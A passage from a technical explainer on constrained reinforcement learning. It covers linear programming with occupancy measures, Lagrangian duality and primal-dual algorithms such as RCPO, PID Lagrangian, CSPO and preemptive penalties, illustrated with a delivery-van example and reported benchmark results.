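where W stands for "unless and until": there is no levy unless and until there is a warrant. A formula is true or false of a whole episode, so the constraint requires it to be true with probability one, or at least 1 − δ.

A policy can obey the warrant rule only if its state records whether a warrant exists, just as the state in Sauté RL records the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues leave logical rules out of their comparison of the seven forms, but note that such rules make it easier to use human knowledge and have led to shields, which block actions that would break a rule. They also mention constraints in ordinary language. These are easier for most people to write, but someone or something then has to interpret them.

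### Three criticisms of constrained criteria

Besides their complaint about choosing the threshold, García and Fernández object that the constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also object that the methods tie risk to the return or its variance, which does not suit most dangerous settings.

Every form of constraint requires someone to choose a threshold. Even for a total ban, someone must decide which states are unsafe. But including the budget in the state makes a bad choice easier to correct. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested them at 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. Moghimi and Ávila Pires plot the return of one trained policy against its budget, so a designer can see how much extra return a looser limit would bring before choosing one.

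Limits at every step guard against short-term harm from the finished policy, provided that the cost function registers the danger early enough to avoid it. They don't protect anyone while the system is still learning which actions are dangerous. Some researchers instead require that the system can always return to its starting state, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

The objection about return and variance applies to most of the constraints that García and Fernández surveyed. It is much weaker against constraints on a separate cost or a set of unsafe states. The van that always drives fast satisfies any limit on the variance of its fee, but it violates any limit below 0.2 on expected crashes per delivery.

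## Exact solution by linear programming and Lagrange multipliers

If a designer can list every state and action of a CMDP and knows all the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, a linear program finds the best feasible policy exactly. The method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, instead of by its action probabilities.

### Occupancy measures

These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure. For state s and action a,

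x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Early steps count for more than later ones, as they do in the return, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, the expected return is

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

and each expected cost has the same form with Cᵢ in place of r. Return and costs are therefore linear in x. They are not generally linear in the action probabilities, because a different action in one state also changes how often the policy visits the other states.

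Some tables of frequencies don't belong to any policy. A van can't leave a place more often than it arrives there or starts there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, every occupancy measure satisfies a flow-conservation equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Conversely, as Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains, any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The CMDP is therefore the linear program

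max 1/(1 − γ) · Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the flow equations, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − γ) · Σ x(s, a) Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Kushwaha and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the program, so dᵢ has to be a limit on the average cost per step rather than on the discounted total.

Suppose that a crash now sends the van to a garage, where it earns nothing for one step before returning to the depot. The van starts at the depot, γ is 0.9, and the limit on discounted crashes is 0.5. The program has three unknowns, the frequencies of fast trips, slow trips and repairs:

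x_fast + x_slow = 0.1 + 0.9 (0.8 x_fast + x_slow + x_repair)

x_repair = 0.9 × 0.2 x_fast

The return is 100 x_fast + 60 x_slow and the expected discounted crash count is 2 x_fast, so x_fast can be at most 0.25. The best solution has x_fast = 0.25, x_slow = 0.705 and x_repair = 0.045, with a return of 67.3.

To turn the solution back into a policy, one divides each frequency by the total for its state:

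π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

At the depot this gives 0.25 / 0.955, so the van takes the fast route on about 26% of its trips. The figure is slightly above 25% because the van can't crash while it is in the garage. (In a state that the policy never visits, any action will do.)

The same division shows why stationary policies suffice in a CMDP. Applied to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that remembers the whole past, it produces a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and so the same return and costs. The stationary policy may still incur those costs at different times, because an occupancy measure doesn't record when each state-action pair occurred.

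### How much randomness the best policy needs

A linear program that has a solution always has one at a corner of its permitted region. Without cost limits, the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A cost limit can exclude the best of these policies and create a new corner between two of them, as in the van example.

At a corner, the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of cost limits. Every state the policy visits has at least one positive frequency, so with m cost limits the policy can use at most m additional actions in total. With one limit and ten thousand states, some optimal policy is therefore deterministic everywhere except in at most one state, where it mixes two actions. Szepesvári credits this result to Altman's book.

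The mixture can depend on where the agent starts, because the limit applies to an average over starting states. In an ordinary finite MDP, one policy is best from every starting distribution. In Szepesvári's two-state example, moving right earns reward but counts against the constraint, while starting on the right helps satisfy it. An agent that starts on the left with probability 0.6 should move right two thirds of the time, but only a quarter of the time if that probability is 0.8.

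Designers may want a deterministic policy because, as Szepesvári points out, it is hard to account for a decision made at random. Linear programming can find a feasible policy when random policies are allowed, but finding a feasible deterministic policy is much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem: given a map of one-way roads between N towns, find a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that completes such a trip has a return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). A shorter loop has a higher return, and a route that never comes home has a lower one. Two constraints can fix the return at exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), so any method that finds feasible deterministic policies also solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

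Using only deterministic policies gives up less when states vary continuously. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a deterministic policy can match the best random policy if no single state ever has positive probability. Small variations in the state can then replace random choice. If the van's state included the parcel's exact weight, and weight affected neither fees nor crashes, the van could take the fast route for the lightest quarter of parcels.

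### The Lagrangian and its dual

Instead of solving the linear program directly, one can charge a price for each unit of cost. The Lagrangian adds to the return a credit for unused allowance and subtracts a charge for any excess:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (dᵢ − Jᵢ(π)), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The prices λᵢ are the Lagrange multipliers. For fixed prices, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − Σᵢ λᵢCᵢ, since the terms λᵢdᵢ don't depend on the policy. The maximum is the dual function

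g(λ) = max L(π, λ) over all π in Π.

For any multipliers λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy. A feasible policy has Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ, so the terms λᵢ(dᵢ − Jᵢ(π)) that L(π, λ) adds to its return are nonnegative. Its return is therefore at most L(π, λ), which is at most g(λ). The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound.

In the original delivery example, without the garage,

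L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p + λ(0.05 − 0.2p) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.2λ)p.

Below λ = 20 the coefficient of p is positive, so the maximum is at p = 1 and g(λ) = 10 − 0.15λ. Above 20 the maximum is at p = 0 and g(λ) = 6 + 0.05λ.

| Price per crash, λ | Route that maximises L | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10 |
| 10 | fast | 8.5 |
| 20 | either | 7 |
| 30 | slow | 7.5 |
| 40 | slow | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 20. The best feasible return is also 7, so the duality gap, the difference between the two, is zero.

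The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is loosened. The best return for a limit d is 6 + 20d, so each extra unit of allowance adds 20. The designer can use this to check the limit. A limit of 0.05 implies that a crash is as bad as losing two fast-delivery fees, so the limit is too loose if the repairs alone cost more than that. In the version with the garage, the multiplier is 14.6 because the reward already includes 5.4 of the damage, which is the discounted value of the slow delivery that the van misses during repairs.

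### When the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for discounted CMDPs, including those with continuous states and actions, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). In the van example, the always-slow policy meets Slater's condition.

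The usual theorem requires a concave objective, and the return is generally not a concave function of the policy, so the proof uses occupancy measures instead. If the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits are averaged, the result still satisfies the flow equations. It therefore belongs to some policy, whose return and cost are halfway between those of the first two. A plot of the best return against the limit therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points.

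For a given λ, the dual function g(λ) gives the height, at the actual limit, of the lowest straight line of slope λ that stays on or above that curve. If the curve has no dents, some such line touches it at the actual limit and the duality gap is zero. If the actual limit falls in a dent, every such line passes above the curve there, so the gap is positive.

Slater's condition also bounds the optimal multiplier. If a policy has return J₀ and stays below a single limit by ξ, then L is at least J₀ + λξ for every λ ≥ 0. With a zero gap, the optimal multiplier is therefore at most (J* − J₀)/ξ, where J* is the best feasible return. For the van this bound is (7 − 6)/0.05 = 20, which equals the optimal multiplier. Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. No policy can stay strictly below a limit of zero crashes, yet the gap is still zero because the dual value is 6, the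 return of always driving slowly. For finite problems, the duality theorem of linear programming gives a zero gap whenever a feasible policy exists.

A neural network can't produce every policy. Paternain and colleagues assume that it can approximate each one to within ε, measured in each state by adding up the differences between the action probabilities. Errors could build up over an endless run, but discounting keeps the total difference between the occupancy measures to at most ε/(1 − γ). The dual value for the network then lies below the best return over all policies by at most

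(B₀ + B‖λ‖₁) ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the other signals and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem.

This bound concerns the dual value, which the network may be unable to achieve with a feasible policy. If the van's network can output only a definite choice of route, the dual value is still 7, because a definite choice maximises L for every value of the multiplier. The best feasible return is 6, which leaves a gap of 1. The curve of best return against limit is now a step from 6 to 10, and the line is above it at this limit. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks do not meet their assumption, since they usually output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

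One test of the theory used a grid in which an agent has to cross one of two bridges, and the shorter route uses the unsafe one. The constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with a probability of 99%. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When the agent instead made one small improvement to its policy per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap grew when the agent had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. The test is only a small illustration of the theorem, but it shows that limiting the set of policies can matter in practice.

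### The right price does not pick out the policy

At λ = 20 every policy ties, just as under a fixed penalty of 20. An algorithm that maximises L exactly at the correct multiplier may therefore return the policy that always drives fast, which is infeasible. The zero duality gap means that the maximum of L at this multiplier equals the best feasible return, but not that every policy attaining that maximum is feasible.

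Szepesvári calls the contrary belief the scalarisation fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins as often as she loses whatever she does. But if she played rock every time, Bob could switch to paper and beat her. Only the even mixture is safe against a change in his play. Likewise, the van's policy has to leave no reason to move the price from 20. At p = 1, a higher price would lower L, and at p = 0 a lower price would. Only at p = 0.25 would no change in price lower L.

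For the van, the constraint supplies the missing information. A positive price means that the best policy uses its allowance exactly, so 0.2p = 0.05. In larger problems the tied policies can be much harder to sort through, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show with a monitoring task. (The four researchers are the same four who proved the zero-gap theorem.)

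An agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and within those limits it should spend as much time as possible in R₀. Time is measured as a long-run average, without discounting.

The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R₀. The agent reaches this limit by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability everywhere. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the shares of time spent in R₀, R₁ and R₂, the flow equation for R₁ is v₁ = ½v₀ + ½v₁, so v₁ = v₀. By symmetry v₂ = v₀, so each share is a third.

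We give the two requirements Lagrange multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. The agent then receives a reward of 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂, minus a constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 that doesn't affect its choices.

| Prices | Best behaviour at these prices | Time in R₀, R₁, R₂ | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5 | return to R₀ at every chance | half in R₀, the rest split in any way | 0.42 |
| λ₁ = 1.5, λ₂ = 1 | stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
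| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1.5 | stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | anything | anything | 0.33 |

When both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, which leaves too little for the other two places. When one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in one place forever. Equal multipliers above 1 make R₁ and R₂ equally attractive but give the agent no reason to visit R₀. The dual value is lowest at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, where it equals the best feasible return of one third. Every place is then worth the same, so all policies tie, including one that never leaves R₁, and the optimal multipliers give no information about which policy to choose.

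### Adding the multiplier to the state

An agent with a memory can solve the monitoring task without randomness by repeating the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the multipliers serve as the memory. During training, the agent receives prices as part of its state and learns the best behaviour for each combination of prices. During use, it follows that policy for a few steps at a time and then updates each price:

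λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (average of rᵢ over those steps − cᵢ)),

where rᵢ is 1 in Rᵢ and 0 elsewhere, cᵢ is the required share of time, and η is a step size. The price of R₁ rises while the agent neglects R₁. Eventually R₁ becomes the most attractive place, the agent goes there, and the price falls again. No single policy in this process is optimal, but the switching between them produces the right shares of time.

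The researchers prove that the long-run averages satisfy every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward is within an amount proportional to η of the best possible. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy exceeds every requirement, and that the steps give an unbiased sample of each policy's long-run behaviour. In their simulation of the three-place task, the agent kept switching between a policy of always leaving R₁ and one of always staying. Its share of time in R₁ missed the target in each ten-step period but averaged a third overall.

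They also trained an agent to watch four regions of a square for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. But the agent had no other reward to maximise, and the requirements left half its time free, so the test provides little evidence of how much reward the method loses.

A guarantee about long-run averages is weak protection against harm. Suppose the van uses this method with η = 1, a starting multiplier of zero and an update after every delivery. It drives fast until the multiplier reaches 20. Each fast trip raises the multiplier by only 0.15 on average, so this takes about 133 deliveries and 27 crashes, four times as many as the limit allows. After that, the van meets the limit, averaging five fast deliveries and one crash in every 20 deliveries. The early excess becomes negligible as a share of all deliveries, but those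 crashes still harm people. Starting the multiplier at 20 would avoid most of them, but finding that value requires knowing the crash probability.

The designer can also store all the policies from such a run and pick one at random for each use. This gives the right average, but the designer would have to keep every network, because averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't average their behaviour.

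### Can one reward express every constrained task?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If this is true, constraints are at most a convenience. Szepesvári argues that CMDPs count against the hypothesis, because a reward on the same states and actions cannot always replace the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the monitoring task.

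Other tasks raise the same difficulty without any costs or limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a reward can express when it depends only on the latest state and action, and give algorithms that determine when no suitable reward exists. In one of their counterexamples, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Traffic conventions have the same structure, since cars may keep left on both of two streets or right on both, but not left on one and right on the other. If a reward made both conventions optimal, left and right would each be optimal on each street, so mixing them would be optimal too.

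Extra memory can resolve this counterexample. If the state records which side the car took on the first street, a reward can depend on whether it takes the same side on the second. In the monitoring task, a reward could likewise depend on whether the agent follows the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, but to write that reward, the designer has to know the solution already. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method avoids this by changing the weights in the reward as it runs, though the constraint remains in the rule that changes them, which contains the required shares of time.

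Adding memory alone doesn't make the hypothesis hold for a limit on average cost. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) study what preferences between lotteries over histories must be like for the hypothesis to hold. A history is everything that happened in a run. They prove that a reward of the kind Abel and colleagues studied, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor. It generalises two conditions from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

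Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constrained objectives can violate two of the classic axioms, and the van violates both:

- **Independence** means that a preference between two options survives when one mixes each of them with the same third option. The van's owner prefers always slow to always fast, because always fast breaks the limit. Now mix each option, at one part in four, with three parts of slow driving. The first mixture is still always slow and earns 6. The second drives fast a quarter of the time, earns 7 and stays within the limit, so the preference reverses.
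- **Continuity** means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Driving fast a quarter of the time is better than always slow, which is better than always fast. But adding any chance of always driving fast to the best policy breaks the limit, so the lottery jumps from better than always slow to worse without ever being equal to it.

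A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these preferences are odd. Under a limit of exactly 0.05, a policy with 0.051 crashes and a return of 7.02 ranks below one with no crashes and a return of 6. Few fleet owners would rank the policies that way because of an extra thousandth of a crash. The others probably have some penalty per crash in mind and use a limit because the penalty is hard to state. This reply is persuasive when the limit is on staff hours, but less so when a regulator sets the limit and the owner has no authority to exceed it, however much the return would increase.

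An outright ban doesn't raise this difficulty, because in a finite problem a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban. This would be true of a ban on levies without a warrant in New York.

Szepesvári criticises the reward hypothesis but doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon methods built for a single reward. When the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, a CMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the multipliers can use those methods to update the policy.

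## Learning with an adjustable penalty

A primal-dual method needs neither a list of states nor known probabilities. It learns the policy from experience while charging a price λ per unit of cost, and it changes the price whenever the measured cost differs from the limit. ("Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.)

### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
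2. Use the record to estimate the policy's return J and cost J_C.
3. Change the policy to increase J − λJ_C.
4. Raise λ if the cost exceeded the limit d and lower it if the cost was below d, but never let λ fall below zero.

For a policy with weights θ, steps 3 and 4 are

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇(J − λJ_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)),

where η_θ and η_λ are step sizes. The learner can estimate the gradient from its record alone, by weighting the gradient of log π(a | s) for each action by the penalised return that followed. Actions that led to better results than usual become more likely.

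PPO-Lagrangian is a common version. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in one round. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used it as a baseline, collecting 20,000 steps per round. One network predicts future reward and another predicts future cost. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate each action's reward and cost advantages, meaning how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average in that state. It then makes up to ten passes over the data to raise the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, stopping early if the KL divergence from the policy that collected the data exceeds a threshold. Finally, it updates λ, which starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.035.

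Some implementations change the last step slightly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) passes the difference between mean episode cost and the limit through Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The penalty weight then changes at a similar pace for large and small violations.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduces RCPO, which trains a single network, the critic, to predict the discounted sum of r − λc, where c is the penalty signal at each step. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ changes slowest. This order matters because every change in λ makes the critic's predictions slightly out of date. RCPO updates λ using the original constraint, measured over whole episodes, so the designer can limit an average or a probability of failure even though the critic learns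 from a discounted sum.

Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%.

| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Fixed λ = 0.1: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
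| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty was too weak for Swimmer and Humanoid and left HalfCheetah with no reward. RCPO came close to the limit on five robots without anyone choosing a penalty, although it finished slightly above the limit on three of them. It clearly failed on Walker2d, where training without any penalty already met the limit and produced more than five times as much reward.

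### The van flips between two policies

Suppose the van's learner finds the exact best policy for the current penalty weight in every round. The weight starts at 0.5 and η_λ is 20, so a round of fast driving raises the weight by 20 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 3 and a round of slow driving lowers it by 1.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Expected crashes per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.5, 3.5, … 18.5 | always fast | 0.2 |
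| 8 | 21.5 | always slow | 0 |
| 9 | 20.5 | always slow | 0 |
| 10 | 19.5 | always fast | 0.2 |
| 11 | 22.5 | always slow | 0 |
| 12 | 21.5 | always slow | 0 |
| 13 | 20.5 | always slow | 0 |
| 14 | 19.5 | always fast | 0.2 |

From round 10 on, the pattern of one fast round and three slow ones repeats forever. Over each cycle the van drives fast 25% of the time, as it would under the best feasible policy, but no single round uses that policy. If training stops at a random point in the cycle, the final policy has a one in four chance of being "always fast", which breaks the limit. Testing the saved policies and keeping the best feasible one doesn't help much, because the only feasible policy in the run is "always slow", which earns 6.

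A smaller step size doesn't stop the flipping, because the best policy still jumps from one extreme to the other when the penalty crosses 20. With η_λ = 2, the penalty takes about 65 fast rounds to reach 20, instead of seven, and then stays within 0.3 of it.

### What an average guarantee covers

The update rule itself limits the average violation. Each round adds at least η_λ(J_C − d) to the price, so after K rounds

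(1/K) Σ (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ₁) / (η_λ K).

If the penalty stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the van example, the first 100 rounds include 30 fast ones and average 0.06 crashes per delivery. The first 1,000 include 255 fast ones and average 0.051.

Ding, Zhang, Başar and Jovanović proved the main theorem of this kind in 2020, for a primal-dual method based on the natural policy gradient. This gradient measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change, rather than the weights. For the van, each round adds η(4 − 0.2λ) to log(p/(1 − p)). The theorem assumes that the gradients are exact, the policy class can represent any action probabilities, and Slater's condition holds. After T rounds, the average shortfall in return and the average violation are then both at most a constant times 1/√T, so halving these bounds takes four times as many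 rounds. The constant does not depend on the number of states or actions.

The theorem holds even though the return is not concave, but it compares the average cost over all rounds with the limit, so slack in one round cancels a violation in another. In the van's cycle, the excesses over the limit are 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, which add up to zero. If only the positive excesses count, the average is 0.0375 per round, however long training lasts. The cancellation is acceptable if the limit is a cap on total repairs in a year and each policy makes the same number of deliveries, but not if every version of the system must be safe to use.

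Tessler and colleagues instead prove that RCPO's policy and multiplier λ converge with probability one to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint. They assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible and that λ changes ever more slowly relative to the policy. The fixed point need not be the best feasible policy. Convergence proofs for algorithms that update two quantities at different speeds also usually require the best policy to change smoothly with λ, but the van's best policy jumps at λ = 20.

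### Why the price overshoots

Real algorithms improve the policy a little at a time instead of jumping to the best response. For the van, the gradient updates are

p ← p + η_p(4 − 0.2λ)

λ ← λ + η_λ(0.2p − 0.05).

Suppose p is above 0.25 and the penalty λ is below 20. The penalty rises, but p keeps growing until λ passes 20. Then p starts to fall, while λ keeps rising until p is back at 0.25. By then λ is well above 20, so p keeps falling below 0.25. The penalty therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after p. With η_p = 0.05 and η_λ = 20, one cycle takes about 32 rounds. If both updates use the old values of p and λ, the swings nearly double in size every cycle until p reaches 0 or 1.

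Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this quarter-cycle delay from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to oscillate. The oscillations can die out if the return and cost have the right curvature, but the van's return and cost are linear in p, so its oscillations don't die out. Convergence proofs also tend to require the multiplier to change slowly, and Stooke and colleagues point out that this may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

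Their remedy is to use all three terms of a standard industrial controller, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest change in cost).

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as the cost returns to it. In the van's equations, this term acts like friction and shrinks the swings. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it can be unstable. On a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the cost under the ordinary update swung above and below the limit throughout training. The PID update damped these swings and greatly reduced the violations.

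Sootla and colleagues had less success with the PID update. They compared it with the ordinary update while testing Sauté RL and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a car has to reach goals, mean cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 without.

### Making the last policy the right one

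Another approach is to change the problem so that one policy is clearly best at the right price. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Belouadah and colleagues show that the policy then faces an effective price of

max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d)),

where ρ sets the strength of the extra penalty, and the multiplier takes on this value for the next round.

With ρ = 1,000 and a starting multiplier of zero, the van's best policy in the first round makes the effective multiplier 20, the value at which the two routes tie. This requires an excess of 0.02 crashes, so p = 0.35. The multiplier then becomes 0 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. In the second round the best policy is p = 0.25, and it stays there.

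This works so quickly because the learner knows the crash rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate from 400 deliveries, the standard error is about 0.011, which shifts the penalty by 11. A smaller ρ reduces the effect of noise but weakens the correction. Belouadah and colleagues say that in deep reinforcement learning the shared ρ can make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate, so ρ often needs careful tuning for each task.

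Rozada and colleagues instead add two small quadratic terms to the Lagrangian. One discourages large actions, and the other, (τ/2)λ², pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. These terms damp the swings. Under assumptions that include concave action values, they prove that the policy itself converges, not just its average over rounds. However, it converges to the solution of the altered problem, where the policy exceeds the limit by τλ if λ is positive and below its upper bound. With λ near 20 and τ = 0.0001, the van would cause 0.052 crashes per delivery instead of 0.05, and with τ = 0.001 it would cause about 0.07. A designer can tighten the limit to compensate. A smaller τ also reduces the error, but it weakens the damping, so the method has to take smaller steps.

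### Correcting at the boundary

CSPO, short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, starts from the smallest change in the policy's weights that would bring the cost back to its limit. If g is the excess cost and ∇g its gradient, the linear approximation gives

Δθ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g.

At p = 0.5 the van's excess is 0.05 and its gradient is 0.2, so the change is −0.25, which leads exactly to p = 0.25. Because real estimates are noisy, CSPO aims for only a fraction α of this change. It adds the correction to the ordinary price:

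effective price = λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖².

(The algorithm also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This resembles the proportional term in PID control, except that it applies only when the constraint is violated and is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. Because it is zero for feasible policies, it doesn't change which of them is best.

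The correction replaces the sudden jump in the van's best policy with a gradual change on one side. At a penalty of 19.9, the ordinary best policy always drives fast, while CSPO's best policy with α = 0.3 has p = 0.32. At 20.1, both methods always drive slowly, because the correction has no effect below the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO against eleven other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five training runs per task and ten million steps per run. They set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. Recovery time is the average number of rounds from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.

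| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost, recovery | PPO with PID: return, cost, recovery | CSPO: return, cost, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 21.8, 22.0, 7.1 | 6.4, 25.1, 6.5 | 23.8, 23.7, 3.1 |
| Car reaching goals | 27.7, 26.8, 7.2 | 6.2, 24.6, 6.1 | 27.1, 24.0, 4.2 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 3,134, 24.3, 14.0 | 3,190, 25.3, 8.9 | 3,232, 24.5, 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1,841, 24.6, 26.3 | 2,798, 24.2, 9.3 | 2,008, 15.5, 8.2 |

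CSPO's final cost was below the limit on all nine tasks, and it recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every one. PID control also shortened recovery on seven tasks, but it lost most of the return on the navigation tasks. An augmented Lagrangian method recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, at least four other methods had higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit.

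Faster recovery also doesn't always mean fewer violations. During training on the point robot's goal task, CSPO had 66 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 112. When the same robot had to press buttons, CSPO had 104 and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. On Ant, both methods had about 122. CSPO shortens violations, but its correction starts only after one occurs.

### Charging before the limit

The preemptive penalty of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, begins while the policy is still feasible. There is no separate multiplier to update. The objective instead contains a barrier, a charge that rises more and more steeply as the excess g approaches zero from below:

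φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²

φ(g) = τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The constant τ here is unrelated to the τ in the previous method. The slope of the barrier acts as the penalty weight, which is 1/(τ|g|) well inside the limit and never rises above τ. Yang and colleagues also give the learner a small bonus near the boundary for actions that reduce cost.

Without the bonus and with τ = 40, the van's best policy is p = 0.24375, where the slope is exactly 20. Its return is 6.975, which is 1/τ less than the best feasible return, and it doesn't oscillate because the penalty per crash adjusts immediately when the policy changes. But with τ = 10, the penalty can't rise above 10 per crash, so the barrier fails and the best policy is to drive fast every time. A designer therefore needs to set τ above the correct multiplier, which is usually unknown.

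Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under speed limits, with six runs per method. They set each cost limit at half the cost incurred by a robot trained without one.

| Robot and cost limit | Ordinary multiplier: return, cost | Preemptive penalty: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,307, 260 ± 40 | 1,342, 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 2,786, 296 ± 61 | 3,573, 313 ± 18 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,444, 467 ± 110 | 3,752, 448 ± 9 |
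| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303, 515 ± 294 | 3,747, 432 ± 16 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The preemptive penalty kept average cost below the limit on all four robots and achieved the highest return of the five methods. The much narrower ranges are the most useful result, because a designer who trains only one policy needs different runs to give similar results.

The theory is less convincing. Yang and colleagues claim that, from any starting policy, their method's total violation is smaller than that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. This can't hold for every CMDP, because if all policies have the same cost, both methods have the same violations.

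### How much tuning is left

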